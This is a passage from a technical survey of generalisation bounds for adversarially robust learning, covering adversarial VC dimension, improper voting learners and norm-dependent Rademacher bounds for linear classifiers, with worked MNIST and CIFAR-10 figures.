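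Sauer's lemma turns this number into a count. A class of VC dimension V produces at most (en/V)^V patterns on n points, where e is 2.718 and n is at least V. Beyond V points the count therefore grows as a power of n, no longer exponentially. The Rademacher complexity of N patterns is at most √(2 ln N / n), so with probability at least 1 − δ every classifier in the class has a natural generalisation gap of at most

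2√( 2V ln(en/V) / n ) + 3√( ln(2/δ) / 2n ).

For halfspaces in ten dimensions, V is 11. At 95% confidence the bound is 30 percentage points with 10,000 examples and 3.7 points with a million.

### Folding the adversary into the classifier

Whether an attack on x succeeds depends on the classifier's answers throughout the ball around x, so labels at the training points are no longer enough. Cullina and colleagues deal with this by replacing each classifier h with a corrupted version that faces no adversary. At an input x, the corrupted classifier outputs

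- +1 if h answers +1 everywhere within ε of x,
- −1 if h answers −1 everywhere within ε of x,
- a special symbol, "always wrong", if h gives both answers within ε of x.

For example, the threshold at 0 with ε = 0.25 becomes a classifier that outputs +1 above 0.25, −1 below −0.25 and "always wrong" in between. The ordinary risk of the corrupted classifier equals the adversarial risk of h.

A corrupted classifier has three possible outputs, but its loss on a labelled example is still 0 or 1, so Cullina and colleagues count error patterns. An error pattern on n labelled examples is a string with a 0 for each example the corrupted classifier gets right and a 1 for each it gets wrong. The *adversarial VC dimension*, V_ε, is the largest n for which the class's corrupted classifiers produce all 2^n error patterns on some n labelled examples. At ε = 0 it equals V, because with fixed labels each label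 pattern corresponds to one error pattern.

From here the classical proof goes through with V_ε in place of V. Sauer's lemma limits the number of error patterns, this limits the Rademacher complexity of the adversarial losses, and the gap bound above follows for adversarial risk. For a learner that picks the classifier with the lowest adversarial training risk, excess adversarial risk over the best in the class stays below the accuracy target ξ, with probability at least 1 − δ, once n reaches

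C · ( V_ε log(V_ε/ξ) + log(1/δ) ) / ξ²,

where C is a universal constant. The budget enters only through V_ε.

### Why the budget drops out for halfspaces

Thresholds on a line show the cancellation. A threshold t withstands attacks on both a positive example at p and a negative example at q only if t is at least ε below p and at least ε above q, so p − q must be at least 2ε. It fails on both only if p − q is less than 2ε. No such pair allows both outcomes, and two examples with the same label also don't allow every combination of success and failure, so V_ε is 1 at every budget.

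Cullina and colleagues proved in general that V_ε is d + 1 for halfspaces in d dimensions, against any adversary whose budget is finite in one of the usual norms. A halfspace classifier predicts the sign of ⟨a, x⟩ − b. Multiplying a and b by the same positive number leaves the classifier unchanged, so we can scale them so that the largest change a budget of 1 can make to ⟨a, x⟩ is 1. An adversary with budget ε can then lower the score y(⟨a, x⟩ − b) by up to ε, and the classifier withstands the attack when its score exceeds ε.

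Now take n labelled examples with n greater than d + 1, and let s_1, …, s_n be their scores. The scores are linear functions of the d + 1 numbers in a and b. With more scores than free numbers, there are fixed weights w_1, …, w_n, not all zero, for which Σ w_i s_i = 0 whichever halfspace produced the scores. Reversing all the signs if necessary makes the sum of the weights non-negative. Then

Σ w_i (s_i − ε) = −ε Σ w_i ≤ 0.

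No halfspace can be right wherever w_i is positive and wrong everywhere else. It would need s_i − ε to be positive where w_i is positive, and zero or negative where w_i is negative, which would make the sum on the left positive. But the right side, −ε Σ w_i, is never positive. So no set of more than d + 1 examples is shattered, whatever the budget ε.

The dimension is also at least d + 1, because one point on each axis can be placed far enough from the origin that halfspaces separate these points and the origin in every way, by a margin of more than ε. Only an adversary with unlimited movement in some direction lowers the dimension. If the adversary can set one coordinate to any value, it can make any halfspace that gives this coordinate weight wrong on every input. Only halfspaces that ignore the coordinate are then useful, and the dimension drops to d.

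### How a worst case hides the Gaussian increase

Schmidt and colleagues asked whether an adversary raises the number of samples needed to learn halfspaces. Cullina and colleagues answered that the distribution-free bound does not rise. This is consistent with the Gaussian lower bound, which grows with ε², because the worst case over all distributions already requires many samples without an adversary.

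Suppose that d + 1 points that halfspaces can shatter are equally likely, and that a coin toss decides each point's label. A learner knows only the labels of the points in its sample and has to guess the rest. Its expected error is at least ½(1 − 1/(d + 1))^n, which is 45% for d = 10,000 and n = 1,000, even though some halfspace labels every point correctly. An adversary doesn't change this if the points are far enough apart. In the worst case, then, a learner needs on the order of d examples at every finite budget, including ε = 0.

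The number of examples required in the Gaussian model rises from one to at most order √d, which is still below d, and the worst-case bound gives no information for sample sizes below d. For halfspaces in the 10,000 dimensions of the worked example, the VC bound stays above 100 percentage points until n reaches about 375,000, so it doesn't rule out the gap of almost 100 points found there. The VC bound is therefore no evidence that the gap stays constant as ε changes, even though the bound itself does.

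### Classes whose dimension changes with the budget

Cullina and colleagues also built a class for which the adversarial dimension exceeds the ordinary one by as much as desired. The inputs are points of a d-dimensional grid with integer coordinates. Each classifier labels one grid point +1 and every other point −1. The class has VC dimension 1, since no classifier labels two points +1.

Suppose the adversary has an ℓ∞ budget of 1 and there are d negative examples, where the i-th has −1 in coordinate i and 1 in every other coordinate. There are 2^d classifiers whose special point has only zeros and ones as coordinates. If coordinate i of the special point is 0, the point is at distance 1 from the i-th example, so the adversary can move the example onto it. If coordinate i is 1, the distance is 2 and the attack fails. These classifiers therefore produce all 2^d possible error patterns on the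 d examples, so V_ε is at least d.

For ε below 1 the adversary cannot reach another grid point, so the dimension is still 1. At ε = 1 it jumps, and from then on it stays between d and 2d. The upper bound holds because an attack on a negative example succeeds exactly when the example lies in the cube of half-width ε around the special point, and axis-parallel boxes in d dimensions shatter at most 2d points.

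*VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) gives a more extreme construction that works in ordinary space at any ε above zero. It starts with any number of points whose ε-balls do not overlap. Each subset of these points gets one classifier, which outputs −1 at one private point inside the ball of each member of the subset and +1 everywhere else. Three points, for example, give eight classifiers and 12 private points. No two classifiers share a private point, so the VC dimension V is at most 1. But if all the original points are positive examples, the adversary can cause each classifier to err on exactly the points in its subset, so every error pattern occurs. The adversarial dimension can therefore be arbitrarily large while V stays at 1, and no formula in V alone can bound it.

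The dimension can also fall sharply. Montasser and colleagues consider the class of all possible classifiers on an infinite set of inputs, which has infinite VC dimension, and an adversary who can turn any input into any other. This adversary can make any classifier that uses both labels wrong on every input, so the learner only has to choose between "always +1" and "always −1". If one of these is perfect, one example is enough to tell which.

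Cullina and colleagues left neural networks as an open problem. Qi and Wilder (2019), in *Adversarial VC-dimension and Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, claimed that for networks of threshold units the usual bound, of order E log E for E connections, also holds under attack. The claim may be true, but their argument does not establish it. They corrupt each first-layer unit separately and multiply the pattern counts, but a single perturbation affects all the units at once, and the separately corrupted outputs do not determine what the network does. Suppose a shift to the right flips one unit and a shift to the left flips another. Their argument counts both units as "always wrong", but no single shift flips both, so a network that errs only when both flip together is robust at that input.

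### A limited number of corruptions per input

When the list of possible attacks is finite, the number of ways a class can label the data is manageable for every class. Feige, Mansour and Schapire (2015) introduced a model in which the adversary can replace each input with one of k known corruptions. Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour (2022) extended it to infinite hypothesis classes in *Improved Generalization Bounds for Adversarially Robust Learning*.

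The model is a zero-sum game played on a training sample. The learner chooses a classifier, the adversary chooses a corruption for each input, and the share of errors is the adversary's gain and the learner's loss. Both players may randomise. Suppose an input has three possible corruptions and the class has three classifiers, each wrong on a different corruption. An adversary who knows the learner's classifier can always cause an error. If the learner draws one of the three at random after the adversary has moved, the adversary causes an error only a third of the time. A mixture of classifiers can therefore have a lower adversarial risk than any classifier in it.

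To find a good mixture, the algorithm keeps a weight on every corrupted version of every training example. In each round, the learner finds the classifier with the lowest weighted error, which is an ordinary training problem with no adversary. The adversary then raises the weights of the corruptions on which this classifier failed, so errors on them count more in the next round. After enough rounds, the average of the classifiers is close to the learner's best mixture on the sample.

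The sample size in the first version of this work, from 2018, is of order

( k log k · V + log(1/δ) ) / ξ².

The 2022 journal version of Attias and colleagues gives

( k V · (log kV)^(3/2 + α) + log(1/δ) ) / ξ², for any α > 0.

Both grow slightly faster than k. Feige, Mansour and Schapire gave a bound of order log(N/δ)/ξ⁴ for a class of N classifiers. It contains no k, but it doesn't apply to infinite classes and grows much faster as the accuracy target ξ gets smaller.

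A factor of k comes from the way the proofs handle mixtures, whose error on a corrupted input is a fraction between 0 and 1. For a single classifier, simple counting does much better. With n examples and k corruptions of each, only nk points matter. By Sauer's lemma the class produces at most (enk/V)^V label patterns on these points. The labels on the nk points settle which of the n examples the adversary can defeat, so there are at most (enk/V)^V error patterns too. To shatter n examples the class needs 2^n of them, which requires

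n ≤ V log₂(enk/V).

For k ≥ 2, the adversarial VC dimension is therefore at most of order V log k, and the sample size for a single classifier depends on k only through log k.

In 2019, Montasser and colleagues obtained nearly logarithmic dependence with a rule that combines several classifiers. They wrote that they did not know whether minimising adversarial training risk within the class could match it, but the pattern count shows that it can. They also found that a learner that must choose a member of the class sometimes cannot avoid a factor of log k. In their construction with private points, the number of these points in each ball grows exponentially with the number of examples that the class shatters.

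### From a number of corruptions to a radius

Digital images have a finite number of corruptions, so the count can be turned into a statement about ε. Each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image is an integer from 0 to 255. If the adversary may change every value by up to m grey levels in either direction, the budget is m/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, and an image has

k = (2m + 1)^3072

possible versions, ignoring the limits at black and white. Its logarithm is 3,072 · log₂(2m + 1). The table gives this logarithm, and the number of training images at which the gap bound falls to 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, for a class of VC dimension 1.

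| Grey levels m | Budget ε | log₂ k | Images for a 10-point bound, V = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 18,000 |
| 1 | 1/255 | 4,900 | 2.8 million |
| 4 | 4/255 | 9,700 | 5.6 million |
| 8 | 8/255 | 12,600 | 7.2 million |
| 16 | 16/255 | 15,500 | 8.8 million |

Once m exceeds a few grey levels, each doubling of the radius adds about 3,000 to log₂ k. Going from 8/255 to 16/255 raises the required sample size by less than a quarter, while a bound proportional to k would grow by a factor of about 10^885. The largest increase comes from going from no adversary to a single grey level, which multiplies the required sample size by more than 150.

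The bound is nonetheless useless at ordinary sample sizes. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and at 8/255 the bound for VC dimension 1 exceeds 100 percentage points. Halfspaces on these images have VC dimension 3,073, and the bound requires about 21 billion images for a 10-point guarantee. The theorem of Cullina and colleagues gives the same guarantee for halfspaces with about 25 million images, at every budget.

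Most of this difference comes from counting perturbations that do not matter. The score of a linear classifier is lowest at a corner of the ℓ∞ ball, so an adversary who can reach the corners gains nothing from the other points. There are 2^3072 corners at any radius. Counting only these replaces log₂ k with 3,072 and removes the dependence on ε, but the bound is still much larger than the one from the exact dimension. This does not work for a general class, because the classifier may fail at any point in the ball. If the inputs are real numbers instead of grey levels, k is infinite and counting every perturbation gives no finite bound.

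### Learners that step outside the class

A class with infinite adversarial dimension has no uniform bound on the gap, but it may still be learnable. Montasser and colleagues distinguish *proper* learning rules, which must output a member of the hypothesis class, from *improper* ones, which may output any classifier. In ordinary classification, proper rules can learn every class of finite VC dimension. Montasser and colleagues proved that under attack there are classes of VC dimension 1 that no proper rule can learn, even when the class contains a classifier with zero adversarial risk.

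The proof uses the private points again. It starts with 3n positive points with disjoint balls and keeps only the classifiers that are vulnerable at exactly n of them. The target is one of these classifiers, chosen at random, and the data distribution is uniform over the 2n points where the target is robust. A learner with n examples sees at most n of these points and cannot tell which of the unseen points belong to the distribution's support. Any classifier it picks from the class has n vulnerable points. Even if none of them is in the sample, on average at least half are in the support, so the classifier's expected adversarial risk is at least one quarter.

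This classifier has an adversarial training risk of zero, so its expected robust generalisation gap is at least 25 percentage points. A larger sample does not help, because the same construction works for every n. Montasser and colleagues combine the constructions for all n into one class whose VC dimension is still at most 1. Therefore, no bound on the robust generalisation gap that holds for every member of a class can depend on V alone.

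The same problem is easy to solve with a classifier outside the class, on the same data and with the same budget. No two of the classifiers for a given n share a private point, so at most one of any three outputs −1 at any location. A majority vote of the three is therefore always +1, so its adversarial risk and its gap are both zero.

Montasser and colleagues proved that voting works for every class of finite VC dimension and every adversary. When some classifier in the class has zero adversarial risk, their learner proceeds as follows:

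1. For every small subset of the training examples, of size proportional to V, it finds a class member that withstands all attacks on that subset.
2. It expands the training set to include every allowed perturbation of every example, and merges perturbations that all these candidates label in the same way. This leaves a finite list, even when the ball contains infinitely many points.
3. It applies boosting, a method that repeatedly picks a candidate with weighted error below one third and then raises the weights of the points this candidate got wrong. After enough rounds, at least five ninths of the chosen candidates are right at every point on the list.
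4. It draws a small random selection of the chosen candidates, large enough for the majority to remain right everywhere.

The number of voters in the last step depends on the *dual VC dimension* V*, which exchanges the roles of points and classifiers. It is the largest number of classifiers whose outputs form every possible combination of labels as the input varies. V* is always below 2^(V+1), and for halfspaces it is of order V.

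The final vote can be rebuilt from a number of training examples of order V · V*. If this number is s, there are at most n^s possible votes, and each one can be checked against the n − s examples that were not used to build it. The argument for finite classes then applies, and as before it does not involve the budget. Up to logarithmic factors, the learner needs

( V · V* + log(1/δ) ) / ξ

examples, whatever the adversary. If no classifier in the class is perfectly robust, ξ² replaces ξ. Since the vote makes no errors on the attacked training data, its robust generalisation gap in the perfectly robust case is also at most ξ at every ε.

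The learning rule therefore partly determines how the gap depends on ε. For a class of finite VC dimension, one rule can leave a gap of 25 points at an arbitrarily small budget while another has a gap below ξ at all budgets. Adversarial training is closer to the first kind, because it searches for a single network with low adversarial training risk. The distinction is less sharp for neural networks than for halfspaces, since a vote of several networks is itself a larger network. In his thesis *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, Montasser (2023) argues that robust learning has to go beyond both empirical risk minimisation and uniform convergence.

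### What the budget still costs

The factor V* can make the sample size exponential in V, and later work has reduced it. In *Adversarially Robust Learning*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro constructed a learner with optimal worst-case performance. They also showed that their earlier voting rule is not optimal, and neither is any rule they call local, meaning one that uses the adversary's options only around the training examples, as adversarial training does. In 2026, Hanneke and Shaeiri removed the exponential dependence by proving that an adversary raises the distribution-free sample requirement by at most a constant factor.

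A large number of perturbations, k, can still require a lot of computation. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2020), in *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning*, built a robust learner that repeatedly calls an ordinary learner with no defence against attacks. The number of training examples does not depend on k, but the number of calls is of order (log k)², and they proved that methods of this kind cannot avoid some dependence on log k. For the images above at 8/255, (ln k)² is about 76 million. The method also lists every perturbation of every training example, which is infeasible when k has 3,780 digits.

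The number of labels needed, by contrast, can fall as the budget rises. Attias (2024), in *Advances in Robust Statistical Learning Theory*, describes joint work with Hanneke and Mansour on learners that also receive unlabelled examples. They use a stricter kind of shattering, in which a classifier must give each point its assigned label throughout the point's ε-ball. Let U_ε be the largest number of points that the class shatters in this way. When some classifier in the class is perfectly robust, on the order of (U_ε + log(1/δ))/ξ labelled examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors. The learner also needs as many unlabelled examples as a fully supervised method needs labelled ones.

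U_ε never exceeds V and cannot increase with ε, because a classifier that is constant on larger balls is also constant on the smaller balls inside them. Montasser and colleagues note that for linear classifiers and a Euclidean adversary, U_ε equals a classical quantity, the largest number of points the class can shatter with margin ε. If all inputs lie within distance B of the origin and the hyperplanes pass through it, this number is at most (B/ε)² in any number of dimensions. With B = 10, the limit is 100 points at ε = 1 and 25 at ε = 2. The bound falls as ε grows because the assumption about the data becomes stronger, as in Prach and Lampert's nearest-neighbour bound.

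## Linear classifiers: a penalty proportional to the budget

The VC bound for halfspaces is the same at every budget because it depends only on which labels a halfspace can produce, not on how far the inputs lie from its boundary. Other bounds apply to weights of limited size and are tighter when the margin is wide. In these bounds, the adversary adds a term proportional to ε. This term can be negligible or dominant, depending mostly on which norm of the weight vector is held fixed.

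### Fitting random signs

These bounds use Rademacher complexity, the measure of how well a class can fit random signs. For training examples z_1, …, z_n and signs σ_1, …, σ_n chosen by coin tosses, the complexity of a class F is

ℜ(F) = (1/n) · E[ max over f in F of Σ σ_i f(z_i) ],

where the expectation is over the coin tosses. A class with a single function has complexity zero, because the signs average out. A class that can produce every pattern of +1 and −1 on the examples has complexity 1.

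The earlier gap bound contains ℜ_ε, the complexity of the adversarial losses. For linear classifiers, the signed score y⟨w, x⟩, which is positive when the classifier is right, is easier to work with.

The *ramp loss* turns signed scores into losses. It is 1 for scores below zero, falls in a straight line to 0 at a chosen margin ρ, and stays at 0 from there on. It is never smaller than the 0–1 loss, and its slope is never steeper than 1/ρ. By a standard result, Talagrand's contraction lemma, ℜ_ε is then at most C_ε/ρ, where C_ε is the complexity of the worst-case signed scores. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, every w in the class satisfies

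R_ε(w) ≤ R̂_ε(w) + (2/ρ) · C_ε + 3√( ln(2/δ) / 2n ),

with the training risk R̂_ε measured in ramp loss. The budget affects the gap bound only through C_ε.

### The worst-case score

An adversary who moves x to x + t changes the signed score by y⟨w, t⟩. As in the Gaussian model, an ℓ∞ attack can lower the score by ε‖w‖₁. For a general norm, the largest possible reduction is ε‖w‖*, where

‖w‖* = max ⟨w, t⟩ over all t with ‖t‖ ≤ 1

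is the *dual norm* of w. The worst-case signed score is therefore

y⟨w, x⟩ − ε‖w‖*.

The dual of the ℓ_r norm is the ℓ_s norm with 1/r + 1/s = 1. The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms are dual to each other, and the Euclidean norm is its own dual. For w = (3, −4) and ε = 0.1, an ℓ∞ adversary can lower the score by 0.7, a Euclidean one by 0.5 and an ℓ1 one by 0.4.

Because the loss falls as the score rises, the worst-case loss is simply the loss at this reduced score, and training needs no search such as PGD. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) uses this for logistic regression, where the ℓ∞ adversarial loss is

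ln( 1 + exp( −y⟨w, x⟩ + ε‖w‖₁ ) ).

An ordinary ℓ1 penalty is added outside the loss and doesn't depend on the data. The ℓ1 penalty here is inside the loss, so it adds almost nothing on a training point that the classifier gets right by a wide margin. Khim and Loh (2019), in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*, make this explicit for the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − score). The attack raises the average training loss by at most ε‖w‖* times the share of training points with a positive hinge loss under attack, so it adds nothing if every point keeps a score of at least 1.

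### How the penalty enters the complexity

Consider all weight vectors with ‖w‖_p at most W. Write u for the average of σ_i y_i x_i over the training examples, and v for the average of the signs σ_i. Substituting the worst-case score into the definition gives

C_ε = E[ max over ‖w‖_p ≤ W of ( ⟨w, u⟩ − εv‖w‖* ) ].

At ε = 0 only the first term remains, and C_0 is the complexity without an adversary. For a given w, the attack subtracts the same amount from every example, so it can help fit the signs only if their average v is nonzero. Typically, v is about 1/√n in size. A large dual norm helps when v is negative. When v is positive, the second term is at most zero, and equals zero only at w = 0.

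Maximising the two terms separately can only overestimate the maximum of their sum. If M is the largest dual norm in the class, then

C_ε ≤ C_0 + εM · E[max(0, −v)] ≤ C_0 + εM / (2√n).

The ½ appears because v is negative only about half the time. For an ℓ∞ adversary, M is the largest ℓ1 norm that a vector with ‖w‖_p ≤ W can have. The ℓ1 norm of a vector of Euclidean length 1 ranges from 1, when only one weight is non-zero, to √d, when all d weights are equal.

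Yin and colleagues worked out the ℓ∞ case. With 1/p + 1/q = 1 and a universal constant c between 0 and 1, their theorem is

max( C_0, c · εW d^(1/q)/√n ) ≤ C_ε ≤ C_0 + εW d^(1/q)/√n.

The larger of two positive numbers is at least half their sum, so the two sides differ by at most a constant factor. No better proof could remove the term in ε from the complexity. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, extended the result to an attack in any ℓ_r norm and halved the constant in the upper bound:

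C_ε ≤ C_0 + εW · max( d^(1−1/r−1/p), 1 ) / (2√n).

Their lower bound has the same form, with C_ε at least the larger of C_0 and 1/√2 times the extra term. Both papers, like Khim and Loh, also analyse neural networks.

### When the dimension factor disappears

The exponent 1 − 1/r − 1/p is zero or negative when 1/r + 1/p is at least 1. The dual norm of w is then at most ‖w‖_p, so the factor max(d^(1−1/r−1/p), 1) equals 1 for every dimension d. The table gives this factor for d = 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST image.

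| Attack norm | ‖w‖₁ limited | ‖w‖₂ limited | ‖w‖∞ limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 1 | 28 | 784 |
| ℓ2 | 1 | 1 | 28 |
| ℓ1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Limiting ‖w‖₁ removes the factor for every attack in the table. Awasthi and colleagues recommend limiting ‖w‖_p with p no larger than the exponent of the dual norm, and show that any larger p adds a penalty that grows with the dimension.

Part of the factor 28 in the first row reflects the size of the ℓ∞ ball, whose corners lie at a Euclidean distance of 28ε from its centre. A Euclidean adversary with a budget of 28ε would add the same term when ‖w‖₂ is limited. At equal ε, the adversary in the first row is therefore much stronger than the one in the second.

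### The lower bound, and a step that needs repair

The lower bound follows from pairing each sign vector with its negative. The two are equally likely, so it is enough to bound the average of the two maxima in each pair. Reversing all the signs turns u into −u and v into −v.

To show that C_ε is at least C_0, let w maximise ⟨w, u⟩. For the original signs, w achieves ⟨w, u⟩ − εv‖w‖*. For the reversed signs, −w achieves ⟨w, u⟩ + εv‖w‖*. The penalties cancel in the average, leaving ⟨w, u⟩, whose expectation is C_0.

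To show that C_ε is at least of the order of the extra term, take a vector w with the largest dual norm M. In each pair with v different from zero, one member has a negative sign average, −|v|. For that member, either w or −w has a non-negative inner product with u, so the maximum is at least ε|v|M. For the other member, w = 0 achieves zero. The average over the pair is at least ε|v|M/2. By Khintchine's inequality the expected size of v is at least 1/√(2n), which gives

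C_ε ≥ εM / (2√(2n)).

Yin and colleagues' own proof takes a different route, and one of its steps is not quite right. They argue that the best w has the same signs as u, and so replace the maximum in C_ε, for an ℓ∞ attack, with

W · ‖u − εv · sgn(u)‖_q.

This is correct when the signs sum to zero or less. When v is positive, the penalty discourages large weights, and the best w has w_i = 0 wherever |u_i| is below εv. The replacement allows w_i to take the opposite sign from u_i, which turns the penalty into a gain. When u = 0, for example, the true maximum is zero, but the replacement gives εvW d^(1/q).

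So for a positive sum, the claimed equality is only an upper bound. That is enough to prove the upper half of the theorem, but the lower half does not follow from the proof as written. The pairing argument proves the lower half with c = 1/(2√2), about 0.35, whereas the original proof would give 0.71. The larger value cannot hold in general, because the upper bound of Awasthi and colleagues is 0.5 in the same units when C_0 is negligible. The theorem is still correct as stated, because it requires only that some constant exists.

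### A worked example with 784 pixels

Let d = 784, let every input have Euclidean length at most 10, and limit ‖w‖₂ to 1. Without an adversary, C_0 is the expected length of u. Because the signs are random, the cross terms in the squared length average to zero, so C_0 is at most 10/√n. An ℓ∞ adversary adds at most 28ε/(2√n) = 14ε/√n. This is 1.4/√n at ε = 0.1 and 4.2/√n at ε = 0.3, which are 14% and 42% of the 10/√n bound.

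If instead ‖w‖₁ is at most 1, the extra term is ε/(2√n), which is 28 times smaller. The natural term is still at most 10/√n, because ‖w‖₂ never exceeds ‖w‖₁. The table gives the resulting bound on the gap for ρ = 1, n = 60,000 and 95% confidence.

| Budget ε | Extra term, ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1 | Gap bound | Extra term, ‖w‖₁ ≤ 1 | Gap bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9.8 points | 0 | 9.8 points |
| 0.1 | 1.4/√n | 11.0 points | 0.05/√n | 9.9 points |
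| 0.3 | 4.2/√n | 13.3 points | 0.15/√n | 10.0 points |

At the same sample size, the VC bound for halfspaces in 784 dimensions is about 76 points for any perturbation budget. The norm bound is much smaller here, but it is useful only if most training images still have a signed score near or above ρ after the attack.

The ℓ1 limit also has a greater drawback than the table suggests, because it can shrink the margin. A classifier with 784 equal weights and ‖w‖₂ = 1 has ‖w‖₁ = 28, so its weights must be divided by 28 to meet the limit ‖w‖₁ ≤ 1. This also divides its scores by 28, so a margin of 1 becomes 1/28, and the factor 2/ρ in the gap bound grows from 2 to 56. Limiting ‖w‖₁ helps only when a classifier with a few large weights can separate the classes well.

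The budget also affects the bound through the margin. Suppose a classifier with ‖w‖₂ = 1 and ‖w‖₁ = 10 gives every training image a signed score of at least 5. An ℓ∞ attack with budget ε can reduce the lowest score to 5 − 10ε, and ρ can be no larger than this if the ramp loss on the training set is to stay at zero. The complexity part of the gap bound at n = 60,000 is then 1.6 points at ε = 0, 2.3 at ε = 0.1 and 5.8 at ε = 0.3. (Choosing ρ after seeing the data makes the bound slightly larger.) The extra term is proportional to ε, but for this classifier the whole bound grows faster than that because the attack also reduces the margin.

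### Two conclusions from one formula

Khim and Loh proved almost the same bound as Yin and colleagues at about the same time. If all inputs have length at most R, and the class limits ‖w‖₂ to M_2 and the dual norm to M, then

C_ε ≤ M_2R/√n + εM/(2√n).

They conclude that adversarial perturbations have "somewhat limited effects" on generalisation error, because the attack adds just one more term that falls as 1/√n. Yin and colleagues conclude that a polynomial dependence on the dimension is unavoidable unless the class limits ‖w‖₁.

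The bounds disagree because each pair of limits holds different quantities constant. Khim and Loh limit the dual norm separately, so the dimension does not appear in their bound. Yin and colleagues fix ‖w‖_p and work out how large ‖w‖₁ can then be. In the example above, setting M = 28 in Khim and Loh's bound gives 14ε/√n, the same extra term as before. *Concave Certificates* derives the bounds of Yin and colleagues and of Awasthi and colleagues from a single expression, ε/√n times the largest dual norm in the class, by inserting the appropriate limit in each case.

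Which reading is more useful depends on how large ‖w‖₁ is for trained classifiers. In the Gaussian example with 10,000 coordinates, the classifier trained on one point had an ℓ1 norm 80 times its Euclidean norm, where the largest possible ratio is 100, because sampling noise had spread its weight over every coordinate. Treating the dual norm as a modest constant in a bound would hide the problem in this example.

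This does not mean that limiting ‖w‖₁ is always best. Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024), in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, point out that W itself depends on the norm, because the class has to be large enough to contain a good classifier. They compare ℓ1 and ℓ2 limits under an ℓ∞ attack when the good classifier and the inputs are each either dense or sparse. For these four cases, the table gives √n times the upper bound on C_ε, calculated with the formula of Awasthi and colleagues for d = 784. Every non-zero entry has size 1, and "sparse" means four non-zero entries.

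| Good classifier | Inputs | ‖w‖₁ limited | ‖w‖₂ limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Dense | 3,007 + 392ε | 784 + 392ε |
| Sparse | Dense | 15.3 + 2ε | 56 + 28ε |
| Dense | Sparse | 3,007 + 392ε | 56 + 392ε |
| Sparse | Sparse | 15.3 + 2ε | 4 + 28ε |

Only comparisons within a row are meaningful, because a dense classifier also has larger scores and a wider margin. When the good classifier is dense, the budget adds the same amount under either limit, and the ℓ2 limit gives the smaller bound at every budget. When the classifier is sparse, the term in ε is 14 times larger under the ℓ2 limit. In the last row, the ℓ2 limit still gives the smaller bound for ε below about 0.44, and the ℓ1 limit does above that, so the best norm for the same data can change with the budget.

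The training algorithm limits the weights even when the learner sets no explicit limit. Tsilivis and colleagues proved that if some linear classifier withstands every attack on the training set, adversarial training by gradient descent with very small steps converges to the direction of the robust classifier with the smallest Euclidean norm. Coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the steepest gradient at each step, converges to the direction of the one with the smallest ℓ1 norm.

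In experiments on synthetic data with an ℓ∞ adversary, gradient descent and coordinate descent had similar generalisation gaps on dense data when there was no attack. With adversarial training and few training examples, the gap for gradient descent was more than 20 percentage points larger than for coordinate descent. The bounds did not predict this difference, because in the dense case the budget adds equally to both. The choice of algorithm can therefore affect the gap more than these bounds suggest.

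The advantage of coordinate descent grew as ε rose from zero to a quarter of the largest budget at which a linear classifier can still fit the training set. Beyond some point the advantage shrinks, and at that largest budget the two algorithms return the same classifier, because only one direction for w still fits the data under attack.

Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024) reach a compatible result in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* by computing the exact limit of the robust test error, rather than an upper bound, for Gaussian inputs as n and d grow in a fixed proportion. When data are scarce, the choice of norm for the regularisation penalty matters more as ε grows, and penalising the dual of the attack's norm can significantly improve both robustness and clean accuracy.

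### When complexity grows and the gap does not

The matching lower bound applies to the complexity of the scores, but the gap itself can behave differently. Chen and colleagues used minus the signed score as the loss. With this loss, the attack's contribution ε‖w‖* cancels from the gap, so the gap is the same at all budgets. The complexity C_ε still contains the extra term because n random signs rarely sum to exactly zero.

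The same thing happens with a class of constant functions. Their average on a sample always equals their expectation, so they have no gap, but their Rademacher complexity is of order 1/√n. In general, the complexity of a class can exceed its largest gap by an amount of the order of the largest average loss divided by √n. When the loss is minus the signed score, the ε‖w‖* part of the average loss is enough to account for the whole extra term.

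The cancellation is incomplete for the ramp loss and the 0–1 loss. Subtracting ε‖w‖* from every score pushes some points across the threshold, and the fraction that crosses can differ between training and test data. The gap can then grow with ε, although the extra term in C_ε does not show by how much.

Because of the cancellation, *Concave Certificates* uses a different measure of complexity, based on how much a loss can change when the data shift. Adding a constant to a loss therefore does not affect the measure. For linear models, the measure is never larger with an adversary than without one. But the resulting bound on the gap shrinks much more slowly with sample size, only as n^(−1/d) in high dimensions. With d = 784 and n = 60,000, that factor is still 0.986.

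### Linear classifiers trained on MNIST

Yin and colleagues tested their predictions on linear classifiers for the ten MNIST digits. They drew 1,000 training images at random for each run to make the gap large enough to see. They trained against an ℓ∞ adversary, minimising the average worst-case cross-entropy loss plus λ times the ℓ1 norm of the weights. Because the classifiers are linear, they could compute each worst-case image exactly.

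With ten classes, the attack lowers the correct class's margin over another class by ε times the ℓ1 norm of the difference between their weight vectors. The bound has the same form as for two classes, but its extra term grows as K^(3/2), where K is the number of classes. At this sample size the bounds are too loose to predict the size of the gap. Even the two-class bound from the worked example, with ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1, is 76 points at ε = 0 and more than 100 at ε = 0.3. The experiments can therefore test only the direction of the trends.

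In the first experiment, Yin and colleagues varied ε and λ and repeated each setting ten times with fresh training images. The robust generalisation gap fell as λ rose. This agrees with the theory but is weak evidence for the ℓ1 norm in particular, because they did not compare it with a penalty on another norm. A large enough penalty of any kind removes the gap by driving all the weights to zero, which also makes the classifier useless.

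The second experiment set λ to zero and varied the number of pixels. The smaller, 196-pixel images replaced each 2-by-2 patch of the original with one pixel equal to the square root of the sum of the four squared values. The larger, 3,136-pixel images replaced each pixel of value a with four pixels of value a/2. Both changes preserve the Euclidean length of every image. The gap increased with the number of pixels.

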